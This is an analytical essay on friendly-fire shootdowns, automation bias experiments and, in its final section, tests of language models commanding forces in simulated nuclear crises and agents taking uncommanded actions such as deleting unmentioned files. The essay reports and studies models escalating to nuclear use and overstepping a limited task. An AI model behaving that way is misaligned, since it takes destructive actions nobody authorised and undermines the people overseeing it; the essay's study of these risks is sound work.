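Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* describes how the anti-air warfare coordinator had a sailor check the published flight schedule, but the sailor found no matching flight. The room was dark, Bandar Abbas and Dubai were in different time zones, and the airliner had left 27 minutes late.

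Captain Will Rogers had permission to fire at 20 miles but held off, because the ship had detected no radar signals that would confirm a fighter. He received correct altitudes until the aircraft was about 15 miles away. Then the sailor who coordinated track information began to report, wrongly, that it was descending at 1,000 feet per mile. That would be a dive of about 6,000 feet a minute at the airliner's speed, but the airliner had climbed at an average of roughly 1,700 feet a minute. The officer advising Rogers on air threats had the correct altitude on a console directly in front of him but passed on the report without looking. Within 20 to 30 seconds of the first report of a descent, Rogers decided to fire.

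Two senior commanders who reviewed the inquiry disagreed about how much this mattered. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, thought the last report of a dive "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted it, because the aircraft was still closing on the ship, had not answered warnings and could have attacked from its true altitude. Crist seems more likely to be right, because Rogers had already held fire once against the supposed F-14, although the aircraft was also much closer by the time he decided to fire.

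### Why the crew reported a descent

Fogarty's medical experts suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which the sailor was sure that an attack was under way and, under stress, misperceived data that did not fit. *Machine Failing* gives two other explanations. In a reconstruction by Captain Kristen Ann Dotterway, the Vincennes had first numbered the airliner's track 4474, but Aegis automatically replaced this with 4131, a number entered by a nearby American ship. The number 4474 then passed to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier, so anyone who asked about 4474 would have received correct information about that aircraft instead of the airliner. The other possibility is that someone read the falling range as a falling altitude.

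Training for stress might help with the first of these errors, but the other two call for changes to the equipment, such as an alert when a track's number changes. In the 1970s Matt Jaffe, a systems engineer at the contractor RCA, argued unsuccessfully for a display of how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing. Without it, operators had to compare readings taken at different times and work out the trend themselves during a battle. The ship's large screens could not show live altitude at all. After the shootdown, Crowe recommended looking at ways to mark aircraft on those screens as ascending or descending.

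Crowe also concluded that Aegis had performed as designed. Kahn and colleagues go further and write that it correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but Crowe's review contradicts this. People had to identify the type of aircraft because Aegis could not. Its data included a climbing track and a Mode 3 code, from which a person could have inferred that the aircraft was an airliner, along with an F-14 label that someone had entered.

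Aegis's automatic mode, Auto-Special, might not have fired on the airliner, depending on how the crew set it. The mode fires at any threat that meets set parameters unless someone stops it. The airliner would not have met parameters that required a descending path, but it would have met them if they required only a closing aircraft labelled as an assumed enemy.

### The Gettysburg

In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg was responsible for the air defence of the USS Harry S. Truman's carrier group in the Red Sea. On 21 December the group launched its first strikes on the Houthi movement in Yemen. The Houthis responded with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles sooner than the crew expected. At about 11:25 p.m. GMT, the Gettysburg began firing at F/A-18s returning to the carrier.

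IFF and Link 16, a data network over which ships and aircraft share their positions, should have identified the jets as friendly. Both had been unreliable for weeks. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes crew members who described stale IFF data and IFF replies that the computer failed to match with tracks from other ships' radars. Air Force Times reports that Link 16 was down from about 6 p.m. until just after 9 p.m. that evening.

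The crew changed shifts while the jets were on their way back, and the new operators did not know that the IFF was faulty, as The Washington Times (2025) reported. This matters because a missing reply is only good evidence when the equipment works. Suppose that a missile never replies and that a working system shows replies from 99 of every 100 friendly jets. Then

$$\frac{P(\text{no reply}\mid\text{missile})}{P(\text{no reply}\mid\text{friendly jet})}=\frac{1}{0.01}=100$$

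so silence is 100 times as likely from a missile as from a friendly jet. If a fault hides half of the friendly replies, the denominator rises to about 0.5 and the ratio falls to 2. An operator who doesn't know about the fault will treat weak evidence as very strong.

The crew's information had other gaps. They had reduced radar coverage to let a helicopter land, and restored it only shortly before the shots. The radar plane overhead was having trouble with its radar. Commanders had reassigned some of the strike jets to hunt drones, which surprised the Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, enough that he called his superiors. Not every unit had received the air-defence plan for the night. People on the cruiser thought all the friendly aircraft had landed, so two that were still flying were tagged "unknown", and the crew mistook them for cruise missiles.

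The crew of the first jet watched a missile rise from the cruiser and assumed it was meant for a drone. They ejected when it turned towards them, just before it hit. The pilot of the second jet switched on the afterburners and tried to outrun another missile, which passed one or two plane-lengths behind. The Gettysburg also targeted a third jet but did not fire.

Just as the firing began, the carrier group's legal officer noticed friendly tracks where the display had shown a cruise missile, and someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The Navy has a code word for possible friendly fire, "Bittersweet", but the battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. Both launches came within about a minute, so only a very quick order could have prevented the second, but the longer delay left the third jet at risk. Investigators thought the admiral commanding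 the group should have stopped the second shot, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*.

### Whom the Navy blamed

The Navy released a heavily redacted version of its investigation in December 2025. The Navy's summary, in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), cites too little joint training, poor cohesion across the group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning nobody challenged the mistake strongly enough. The Gettysburg had operated with the group on only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown. An official in the group told investigators that its joint exercises had been too short for anyone to try a different approach when something failed.

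The investigators criticized the captain most strongly, calling the decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent". They also faulted the crew for relying too much on information from the ship's equipment, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG*. This may have been automation bias, though it is harsh to blame operators for trusting an IFF display when nobody had told them it was broken. A stronger criticism is that several other pieces of data should have identified the jets, and the investigators found that people across the group had enough information and time to prevent the shot.

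The equipment problems were also more widespread than one crew could have known. A Navy official told reporters that the IFF problem was "not just a cruiser issue" but existed across the fleet. Between the shootdown and December 2025, the Navy spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis and started 15 training initiatives. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who commanded the fleet, accepted some blame for failing to assess the combined risk of poor equipment and an unpractised group.

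The two cruisers' errors were nearly opposite. The Vincennes crew reported the wrong altitude although their system had the correct one, while the Gettysburg crew did not realise how incomplete their data was. A rule that operators should trust the system more might have helped the Vincennes crew, but it would have made things worse for the Gettysburg crew.

### Good practice or inevitable accidents

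Both shootdowns bear on an old dispute about whether organisations can run dangerous technology safely. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some accidents are "normal", meaning they are bound to happen in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. The parts of a complex system interact in ways nobody foresees, and tight coupling lets a small failure spread before anyone can step in. Perrow thought these two properties need opposite kinds of management. Tight coupling calls for central control because failures spread fast, while complexity calls for people on the spot who understand the equipment and can use their own judgment.

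Researchers who study "high-reliability organisations" reply that some groups manage this well. Their examples include the Navy's aircraft carriers and nuclear submarines, where crews learn from small failures and let authority move up or down the ranks to whoever has the most experience with the problem.

Kahn and colleagues compare the Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis, which has much the same modes, from manual identification to automatic fire. In 2002 Army guidance made automatic engagement the default for the Patriot. On an Aegis ship, by contrast, several qualified sailors work to identify a track, and they can do so manually even in an automatic mode. A 1991 Navy manual also warned that IFF equipment might well malfunction. Paul Scharre drew a similar contrast in *Army of None* (2018), though *Machine Failing* also quotes Scharre's view that the Patriot fratricides "illustrate how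 normal accidents also can occur in military systems".

Kahn and colleagues use the Vincennes to show that the Navy's way is not safe. The manual they quote also contains a more specific problem, a rule for when time is short and no correct IFF reply arrives: "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". A crew following that rule could shoot at a friendly jet even if they were thoroughly sceptical of machines.

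Their comparison appeared in November 2024, a month before the Gettysburg fired. The shootdown is clear evidence against any claim that Navy practice prevents such accidents. Defenders of that practice can answer that the Gettysburg did not follow it, since the crew was badly integrated with the group, skipped steps and did not challenge a wrong identification. That fairly describes the findings, but it makes high-reliability theory hard to test. If every accident shows that an organisation was not really highly reliable, no accident can count against the theory. Perrow's view has the opposite weakness, because its supporters can explain any number of safe years as luck.

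It is more useful to ask whether the failure was a surprise. Some of the coincidences that night look like a normal accident, particularly the helicopter landing and the trouble on the radar plane. But the IFF and Link 16 faults had been going on for weeks, and a proper handover between shifts would have taken almost no effort. *Machine Failing*, which also predates the shootdown, offers a third explanation that fits these persistent faults better. It argues that military software tends to reach crews with known faults because its users have too little say during design. A fleet-wide software fault is roughly what that theory predicts, but the theory doesn't explain why nobody ordered a cease-fire.

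By a crude comparison, the Navy still shot down fewer friendly aircraft per enemy attack than Patriots did. Between October 2023 and December 2024, the Houthis tried to attack American naval forces more than 200 times, and the Gettysburg's shootdown was the only reported case of a Navy ship downing a friendly jet in that fighting. In 2003, Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft during a campaign in which Iraq launched 23 missiles. This is not a fair measure of the two services, because friendly aircraft may have crossed a Patriot's radar much more often than a ship's, and the Houthi attacks involved drones as well as missiles.

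A good record built up mostly in quiet conditions is also weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose that a friendly jet has four protections: IFF, a data link, a flight plan that everyone has seen, and a colleague willing to object. If each fails one night in ten, independently, all four fail together one night in 10,000. Now suppose that on one night in fifty the fighting is so heavy that each fails half the time. On those nights all four fail with a probability of 1 in 16, and the average over all nights is

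$$\frac{49}{50}\times\frac{1}{10{,}000}+\frac{1}{50}\times\frac{1}{16}\approx 0.00135$$

or about one night in 740. Some 93 per cent of that risk comes from the 2 per cent of nights with heavy fighting. Years of routine patrols would reveal little about it.

The Navy's approach also needs enough trained people, and Breaking Defense reports that the Navy had 18,000 unfilled positions at sea in late 2025. If the safety of Aegis depends on several qualified sailors checking each identification, a shortage of sailors is a safety problem.

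### The shootdowns of 2026

Cases in which one pilot mistakenly shoots at another could help isolate the role of automation. A fighter's radar and IFF depend on software, but a pilot normally chooses the target and fires. If pilots make the same mistakes at about the same rate as automated systems, automatic firing is probably not the main cause.

At the start of March 2026, early in the war with Iran, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15E fighters, whose aircrew all survived. New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) notes that most commentators assumed a Patriot was responsible, but that anonymous sources had told the Wall Street Journal it was a Kuwaiti F/A-18. If a Patriot fired, the case resembles the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, but if the F/A-18 did, a pilot mistook friendly jets for enemies three times without any automatic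 firing mode. The magazine's headline mentions AI, but the article gives no evidence that AI was involved.

It is also unclear whether the F-15Es failed to answer IFF queries or the Kuwaitis failed to receive the answers. Nine months later, the Associated Press's *US military says F-16 went down in the Mideast after 'incorrect targeting'* (2026) still attributed the losses only to "Kuwaiti air defenses".

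In the second case, an American F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026. According to i24NEWS's *US confirms F-16 downed near Strait of Hormuz by another US jet* (2026), officials said that F-16s were defending ships against Iranian drones and missiles when one mistakenly downed another. The pilot ejected, and an uncrewed boat picked him up. Central Command preliminarily attributed the crash to "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", but Slayton (2026) notes in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* that it remained unclear whether anything had hit the jet. A full investigation had begun by 6 December.

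If the officials are right, the F-16 case is better evidence than the Kuwaiti one that such mistakes can happen without a weapon that fires by itself. In both the F-16 case and the Gettysburg shootdown, American jets were flying among drones and missiles that other Americans were trying to destroy. That setting may matter as much as the type of weapon.

Early official accounts deserve caution. In 1988 Crowe first told the public that the Iranian airliner had been flying outside its corridor and diving. Fogarty's inquiry found both statements wrong, as the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported at the time.

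Two days after the loss of the F-16, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, announced that the department would replace the term "friendly fire" with "Incorrect Targeting", saying there is nothing friendly about it. The department defines the new term as "the engagement of U.S. or allied forces by friendly units". In ordinary English, the new term is less precise, because it could also describe a strike on the wrong building. The official definition does not cover civilians, so it would exclude Flight 655, which the directive's term "unintended engagement" includes. Anyone searching for American cases will now have to use both terms.

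### What failed in each case

The table compares these shootdowns with the three Patriot incidents of 2003. In the second Patriot incident, an F-16 pilot fired at the battery, so the table describes the pilot's mistake.

| Case | Identification | Data link | Display | Authority | Training | Cease-fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | Military IFF reply matched to an airliner | Track number may have changed without warning | No live altitude on large screens | Captain fired on unchecked reports | Inexperienced air-warfare coordinator | No correction in the 38 seconds from key to impact |
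| Patriot and Tornado, 2003 | No IFF reply; missile criteria too broad | None to headquarters | Jet shown as a missile | Isolated crew could fire in self-defence | Little practice with false alarms | No abort reported |
| Patriot and F-16, 2003 | Pilot took a Patriot radar for an Iraqi one | Unknown | Battery's display unknown | Pilot fired in self-defence | Unknown | Unknown |
| Patriot and F/A-18, 2003 | Jet or false track labelled a missile | Batteries' reports reinforced the error | Convincing missile symbol | Accounts differ on whether anyone ordered the launch | Crews could not reliably spot false tracks | Officer did not abort after launch |
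| Gettysburg, 2024 | Faulty IFF; jets tagged "unknown" | Link 16 unreliable | Stale IFF data | Admiral did not override the captain | Seven of 45 days with the group | No order for almost five minutes |
| Kuwait and F-15Es, 2026 | Failed, cause not public | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| F-16 near Hormuz, 2026 | Failed, cause not public | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

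Identification failed in every row, but that partly reflects how the cases were chosen. A mistaken shootdown nearly always involves a wrong identification, so the identification column cannot show that this is the weakest part of air defence. The other columns are more informative. In the Tornado and Gettysburg cases, a working data link might have corrected the mistake, but in the F/A-18 case, communication between batteries spread the error. So better networks will help only if they bring in information from a different source.

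The cease-fire column shows how little time a crew can have to correct a mistake. On the Vincennes, the missiles left the ship 17 seconds after the captain turned the key and reached the airliner 21 seconds later. Somebody would have had to notice the error, speak up and persuade the captain within that time. The Gettysburg's group had longer to protect the remaining jets but still gave no cease-fire order.

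### What accident reports leave out

Investigators rarely count how often the same fault was present without causing an accident, which makes it hard to say how much the fault contributed. This is a serious gap in the Gettysburg's case. More than 30 American warships took part in the fighting around the Red Sea, and the IFF fault existed across the fleet, so other crews probably coped with it without shooting down a friendly jet.

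Suppose those ships spent 3,000 nights in the area in total and had faulty IFF on 600 of them. If the fault made no difference, a single shootdown would still have fallen on a faulty night with a probability of

$$\frac{600}{3{,}000}=20\%$$

If IFF was faulty on 2,700 nights, the probability of the coincidence would be 90 per cent, and it would be no evidence that the fault mattered. There are good mechanical reasons to think it did matter, but estimating how much it contributed depends on the number of faulty nights, which the Navy has not published.

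The Navy released four investigations into the Truman's deployment and redacted the Gettysburg's most heavily. Neither Hodges's name nor any punishment appears in it. Air Force Times reports that Hodges was relieved in January 2025, and The Washington Times adds that this followed a standard two-year tour. A senior officer told reporters that they felt no obligation to publish the results "to the world". The Navy can reasonably withhold names for privacy and a radar's limits for secrecy, but many of the conclusions are missing too, so outsiders can't judge whether the remedies match the causes.

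The choice of investigators also affects what they find. *Machine Failing* argues that military boards tend to avoid examining the design process, because their members are usually operators who do not want to implicate senior procurement officials. The Vincennes report mentions Captain Rogers more than 70 times but never mentions RCA, which developed Aegis. Evidence gathered before an accident avoids hindsight and some of this bias. Congress's auditors conducted interviews about Aegis testing between September 1987 and March 1988, for a report that came out three weeks after the shootdown. They found that crews in the tests could work out roughly what type of threat was coming, from where, and when.

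Analysts could recover some of the missing figures from ships' recordings. The Vincennes tapes preserved every track and button press, and the Navy's analysts used them to reconstruct the airliner's last minutes within weeks. If ships keep similar recordings of uneventful periods, analysts could count how often crews labelled a friendly aircraft "unknown" and measure how long it took someone to notice the mistake.

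## Experiments on people who supervise automated systems

Unlike accident investigators, experimenters can count how often people catch a machine's mistakes. They decide in advance which of the machine's proposals will be wrong, then record how many of those proposals people accept.

In some experiments, people must approve each action, as a Patriot crew does in semi-automatic mode, while in others they can only veto it, as in automatic mode. Most of the useful figures come from experiments on approval or on simple advice, and there is little data on vetoes.

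### Students in a simulated cockpit

Research on automation bias began largely with cockpit computers. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA on work from the 1990s, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew a simulated aircraft. They followed a moving target with a joystick and had to press a button whenever a gauge went into the red or the aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half of them also had a computer aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers warned these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and the map never were, so a student who checked them could catch every mistake the aid made.

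The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students who watched the gauges without it missed 0.18. The aid also gave six wrong instructions. Students followed an average of 3.92 of them, or about 65 per cent, although the evidence against each one was on the same screen.

The students estimated that about 82 per cent of the aid's instructions were correct, when the true figure was 94 per cent, so blind faith does not explain their errors. But those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for monitoring made more errors. The aid also improved the students' overall performance, from about 84 correct responses in 100 to about 89. Anyone who looked only at the total would have kept the aid, probably rightly, but might not have noticed that it had introduced a new kind of error.

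### Approval and veto under time pressure

In *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell tested an operator's veto over automated weapons. Twelve people, including students and serving officers, each supervised four simulated drones attacking air defences. In the most automated of four versions, the computer armed and fired the weapons itself, and the operator had up to 30 seconds to veto each action. In the other three, the operator had to fire. Chat messages occasionally removed targets from the list, and an operator who overlooked a message could destroy something that was no longer a target.

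Operators destroyed seven wrong targets in busy sessions, which had many unexpected events, and one in quieter sessions. Each operator had nominally three chances to make this mistake in the busy session and two in the quieter one, so the error rates were about 7 in 36 (19 per cent) and 1 in 24 (4 per cent). Since every operator took part in both sessions, this is reasonable evidence that a high tempo makes such errors more likely.

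The evidence on the veto is much weaker. Operators with the veto hit more wrong targets than those with the two intermediate versions, and Cummings and Mitchell consider this a sign of automation bias. But operators with the least automation also hit more wrong targets than the intermediate groups, and the differences between versions were not statistically significant. Only three people used each version, so a significant result was unlikely. The earlier drone experiments that Cummings and Mitchell cite are also inconclusive. In the first, a system that asked for consent produced the best performance, but a follow-up found no difference.

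The case against relying on a veto in a hurry therefore rests more on arithmetic than on experiments. Let $q$ be the probability that the operator reaches a decision before time runs out, and $c$ the probability that an operator who does so recognises a wrong proposal. The probability that a wrong proposal leads to action is

$$P_{\text{approval}} = q(1-c), \qquad P_{\text{veto}} = 1-qc$$

and the difference between them is $1-q$, the probability that the operator runs out of time. Suppose that $c=0.6$. If operators decide in time on 90 per cent of occasions, 36 per cent of wrong proposals get through under approval and 46 per cent under veto. If they decide in time on only 30 per cent of occasions, the figures are 12 and 82 per cent.

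Requiring approval has a drawback, because in the second case the battery would also fail to fire at 70 per cent of real missiles. The calculation also assumes that operators are equally good at spotting errors under either arrangement. A soldier who knows that hesitation will let a real missile through may approve proposals without checking them, which would remove much of the advantage of requiring approval.

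### Identifying aircraft with an AI adviser

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used the shape of the wings and tail to decide whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary. They had ten seconds for some pictures and seven for others. After a first answer, they received advice described as coming from either an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers varied whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing, and randomised whether the advice was correct.

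People were especially likely to switch when the adviser was described as well tested. Reliance on AI followed a pattern like the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject tend to be overconfident. It therefore did not simply rise or fall with knowledge. Only 25 of the 9,000 people answered the quiz questions about AI correctly.

In 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point took part in the same experiment. *What is Human in Judgment?*, by Kahn and colleagues, compares them with 702 civilians from the earlier sample who were of similar age and had attended university. After adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, the paper estimates that on the easier pictures cadets switched to the AI's answer in 8.3 per cent of the trials where that answer was wrong, compared with 18.2 per cent for the civilians.

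This does not mean that cadets would have caught the other 92 per cent of wrong proposals. A cadet who had already misidentified the aircraft, and then received the same wrong answer from the AI, had no reason to switch but would still have approved the proposal. In practice rounds without a time limit, the cadets identified 77 per cent of aircraft correctly. If they did as well in the real rounds, the wrong answer would have stood in about

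$$23\% + 8\% = 31\%$$

of the trials where the AI was wrong. The civilians managed only 52 per cent in practice, hardly better than a coin toss, so their figure would probably have been higher.

Kahn and colleagues report that cadets and civilians both rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, and conclude that distrust was more common than excessive trust. But the analysis seems to count cadets as rejecting the advice even when they were right, the AI agreed and they sensibly kept their answer. The 236 cadets each saw five easier pictures, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice. If no trials were excluded, the expected number with AI advice would be $236 \times 5 \times 4/9 \approx 524$, which is close to the 516 in the analysis.

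Distrust may still have been a serious problem. The advice was correct in about half of the 516 trials, and cadets who were right 77 per cent of the time would have needed correcting in about 59 of those. They switched to the correct answer in 29, so they may have refused around half of the corrections they needed. This estimate is rough, but it matters for fratricide because an AI that correctly identifies a friendly jet does not protect the pilot if the operator dismisses the identification.

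### When deferring is reasonable

People can defer far more often than the cadets did. In the experiments reported in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), participants saw a series of eight aerial images, each shown for 650 milliseconds and marked as containing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark. Participants decided whether it had shown enemies or civilians, heard a robot's opinion, decided again, and chose whether to fire a missile. They did not know that the robot's opinions were random.

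When the robot disagreed with them, the 135 participants in the first experiment reversed their identification in 58.3 per cent of cases, and the 423 in a second, online experiment did so in 67.3 per cent. In cases of disagreement, accuracy fell from 72 to 54 per cent in the first experiment and from 65 to 41 per cent in the second. Giving the robot a human form made little difference, as participants also reversed their identification in 65 per cent of disagreements with a plain machine that displayed its answer in a text box.

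These figures look alarming, but many of the participants may have been reasoning sensibly from a false belief about the robot. On average they were only about 56 per cent confident in their first answer, and those in the online experiment rated the robot as more capable than themselves. Suppose that someone thinks their own answer has a 56 per cent chance of being right, and that the robot is right 70 per cent of the time. If the two disagree, and their errors are independent, the chance that the person is right is

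$$\frac{0.56 \times 0.30}{0.56 \times 0.30 + 0.44 \times 0.70} \approx 35\%$$

so this person should switch. The mistake was to assume that the robot was competent without any evidence of its record. Skitka's students are a clearer case of bias, because they knew that the gauges were always right and still followed the aid.

It is also unclear whether people defer more to machines than to other people. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 American military cadets work for three months with either a robot or a human adviser in a command-and-control simulation. The cadets then faced a hypothetical choice between the lives of soldiers and civilians. After the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, 49 per cent of those with a robot changed their answer, as did 48 per cent of those with a human. Most of them changed it again when the adviser recommended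 the opposite. The dilemma had no correct answer, so the experiment measured the adviser's influence rather than the cadets' ability to catch errors. At West Point, too, cadets switched about as often for a human analyst as for an AI. Some of what looks like automation bias may be ordinary deference to advice. If so, a human analyst who passes on the same wrong answer could do just as much harm.

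### Checking a language model's work

The best recent figures on LLM agents come from software, where researchers can check objectively whether the agent's work is correct. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each supervised an agent that wrote short Python programs for six tasks. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it visibly failed a set of automatic checks, and in two it passed the checks but contained a hidden defect. The researchers had warned everyone that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants had no strict deadline and could read the code, run their own tests and question the agent before handing over the work.

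Participants found and fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 cases (39 per cent). Their confidence was a poor guide to success, since in 79 per cent of the failures they rated their confidence that the program met every requirement at four or five out of five. Beginner programmers fixed 17 per cent of the defects and advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent. Experience with AI agents did not help.

Time spent was a better sign of whether people had dealt with the defect. They took an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with it and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. This suggests that a supervisor who approves an agent's work unusually fast may not have examined it. It does not prove that slower checking finds more errors, because some of the extra time presumably went on repairs.

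A visible failure seemed to make people more alert, but perhaps only briefly. They caught a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came immediately after a task with a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from just six people, and overall, people did no better after a visible failure than before one. If the effect is real, a staff officer who notices an obvious mistake by a command tool may go back to trusting it after a single correct answer.

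### What reduces the error

Skitka's second experiment, with 144 students, tested several remedies for automation bias. Students given the usual instructions followed an average of 3.84 of six wrong directives, while those taught about the bias and how to avoid it followed 2.59. Neither ordering students to verify every directive nor displaying the word "Verify" beside each one had a significant effect. None of the training reduced the number of events that students missed when the aid gave no alert.

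The researchers did not randomly assign people to attend a military academy, so the West Point result, often read as further support for training, may partly reflect other differences between the cadets and the civilians. The cadets were better at the task and more likely to study science or engineering, and they took the survey three years after the civilians. The statistical adjustments account for some of these differences. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that training to reduce automation bias "could be effective", but that the cadets' training is probably not representative of the average military at present.

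Feedback on real mistakes may help as well. Halfway through the programming experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their first three programs had performed. The share of hidden defects that participants fixed then rose from 28 to 51 per cent. The experiment had no comparison group without feedback, so practice could explain some of the increase.

Half of the crews in Skitka's second experiment had a co-pilot who shared responsibility for monitoring, and these crews made as many errors as people working alone. This casts some doubt on the Navy's practice of having several sailors work on each identification. It doesn't refute the practice, because the co-pilots were students who also had 75 multiplication problems to solve, while an Aegis team consists of specialists with different sources of information.

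**Accountability.** In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues told experienced pilots in airline-type cockpits that they would have to answer for their decisions, and found no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable did check the automation more and make fewer errors, but this may only mean that careful pilots feel accountable. The pilots also tended to remember seeing evidence that had not been there, which gives investigators good reason to want recordings as well as testimony.

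**Committing to a judgement first.** A person who has to identify an aircraft before seeing the machine's answer cannot copy it. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment on planning healthy meals in which measures that forced people to think for themselves reduced their reliance on bad advice. But in both the drone and the aircraft experiments, participants gave their own answer first, and many still abandoned it. Neither experiment had a comparison group that saw the advice immediately, so neither can show how much committing first helped. It probably helps most when people have good grounds for their first answer. In the drone experiment, participants who kept their first answer had started with about 66 per cent confidence, compared with 49 per cent for those who changed it.

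**Showing the evidence.** Displaying the evidence is not enough, since Skitka's students had perfectly accurate gauges in front of them and often did not use them. A better layout can also have mixed results. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes a display that set out a task's requirements and the assumptions a computer-using agent had made. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate. In a command post, the extra speed could be valuable, but the extra confidence could make a wrong approval harder to challenge.

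There is little evidence on how showing uncertainty affects operators. Cummings and Mitchell gave some operators forecasts of when they would be busiest, without showing that the later forecasts were less certain. Under pressure, the operators treated all the forecasts as equally likely and performed worse than people with less help. This suggests that a display should show uncertainty, but the experiment did not test one that did. At West Point, cadets switched answers in 8.5 per cent of trials when the adviser was described as well tested and in 4.6 per cent when it was described as still in testing. Their response to the labels was sensible, but the labels were unrelated to how often the advice was right. A confidence score from a poorly calibrated model could mislead a careful operator in the same way.

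### How far the figures apply to weapons

Most participants were students or online volunteers, and their mistakes harmed no one. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes research on oversight as largely divided between conceptual arguments and controlled studies of mostly artificial tasks. Real danger might make operators more careful, or more likely to stick with the machine's answer. Participants in the drone experiments took the imaginary stakes seriously enough to be more reluctant to abandon a judgement that a target was civilian, but the researchers stress that the task did not resemble military target identification.

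The machines were also wrong far more often than any force would accept. Half of the advice in the aircraft experiments was wrong, the drone experiment's robot did no better than chance, and a third of the programming agent's work contained a hidden defect. Operators of a good system might see an error only once in months, which could make them less watchful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of research in which people made more errors of automation bias with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. If that holds for weapons, the laboratory figures may overstate how often operators catch a rare mistake. But experienced crews know their equipment and the airspace far better than a volunteer knows a task learned ten minutes earlier.

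Even taken at face value, the figures limit how much safety an approval step can add. Suppose that a command tool makes one wrong proposal in 1,000, and that officers catch 40 per cent of them. Wrong proposals then get through at a rate of

$$\frac{1}{1{,}000} \times 0.6 = \frac{6}{10{,}000}$$

Officers would have to catch 90 per cent to reduce the rate to 1 in 10,000. Skitka's best-trained group caught 57 per cent, even though it had perfectly reliable gauges to check against.

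Armed forces could replace these borrowed figures with their own by planting wrong proposals in exercises and recording how many their crews approve. This would also let crews practise recognising false alarms, which the Patriot crews of 2003 never did. A force would need roughly 400 planted errors to measure a catch rate of about 90 per cent to within three percentage points. That number is manageable if spread over many crews and exercises, but the errors would have to be rare enough among the correct proposals that crews did not come to expect them.

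## What tests of language models show about acting without orders

Researchers have tested language models in two ways that people often confuse. In some tests, a model commands a country's forces in a simulated crisis, and researchers record whether it escalates, meaning it takes a more violent or threatening step. In others, a model is given a limited task, and researchers check whether it does things nobody asked for.

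Only the tests that give a model a limited task check for uncommanded action in the strict sense. When a game's rules let a model choose a nuclear strike, launching one may be a terrible choice, but it is not an uncommanded one. An agent given a limited task acts without an order if it deletes a file its user never mentioned, even if the file was worthless.

### Models in command of a crisis

Rivera and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, had five models play the leaders of eight fictional countries over 14 turns. They ran each of three starting scenarios ten times. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. According to the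 summary in Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and their choices depended heavily on how the researchers framed the scenario.

Those models are now obsolete. Kenneth Payne, of King's College London, had three newer ones play against each other, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each led a nuclear-armed superpower in six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself, making 21 games and 329 turns in all. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. The models saw them described in words, without numbers ranking their severity.

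Payne reports the results as percentages, but counts are easier to judge because each model played only 14 sides, 12 against rivals and two against itself.

| Model | Sides played | Reached "tactical use" level | Reached "strategic threat" level | Reached strategic nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14 | 12 | 9 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14 | 11 | 4 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 14 | 9 | 5 | 2 |

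Eight of the 30 actions conceded something to the opponent, and no model chose any of them, even when it was losing. The mildest action any model took was a return to the starting position, which made up about 7 per cent of choices. GPT-5.2's behaviour changed most with the circumstances. It reached the tactical level on one of the six sides it played without a deadline and on all eight it played with a deadline.

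### What the prompts and scoring contributed

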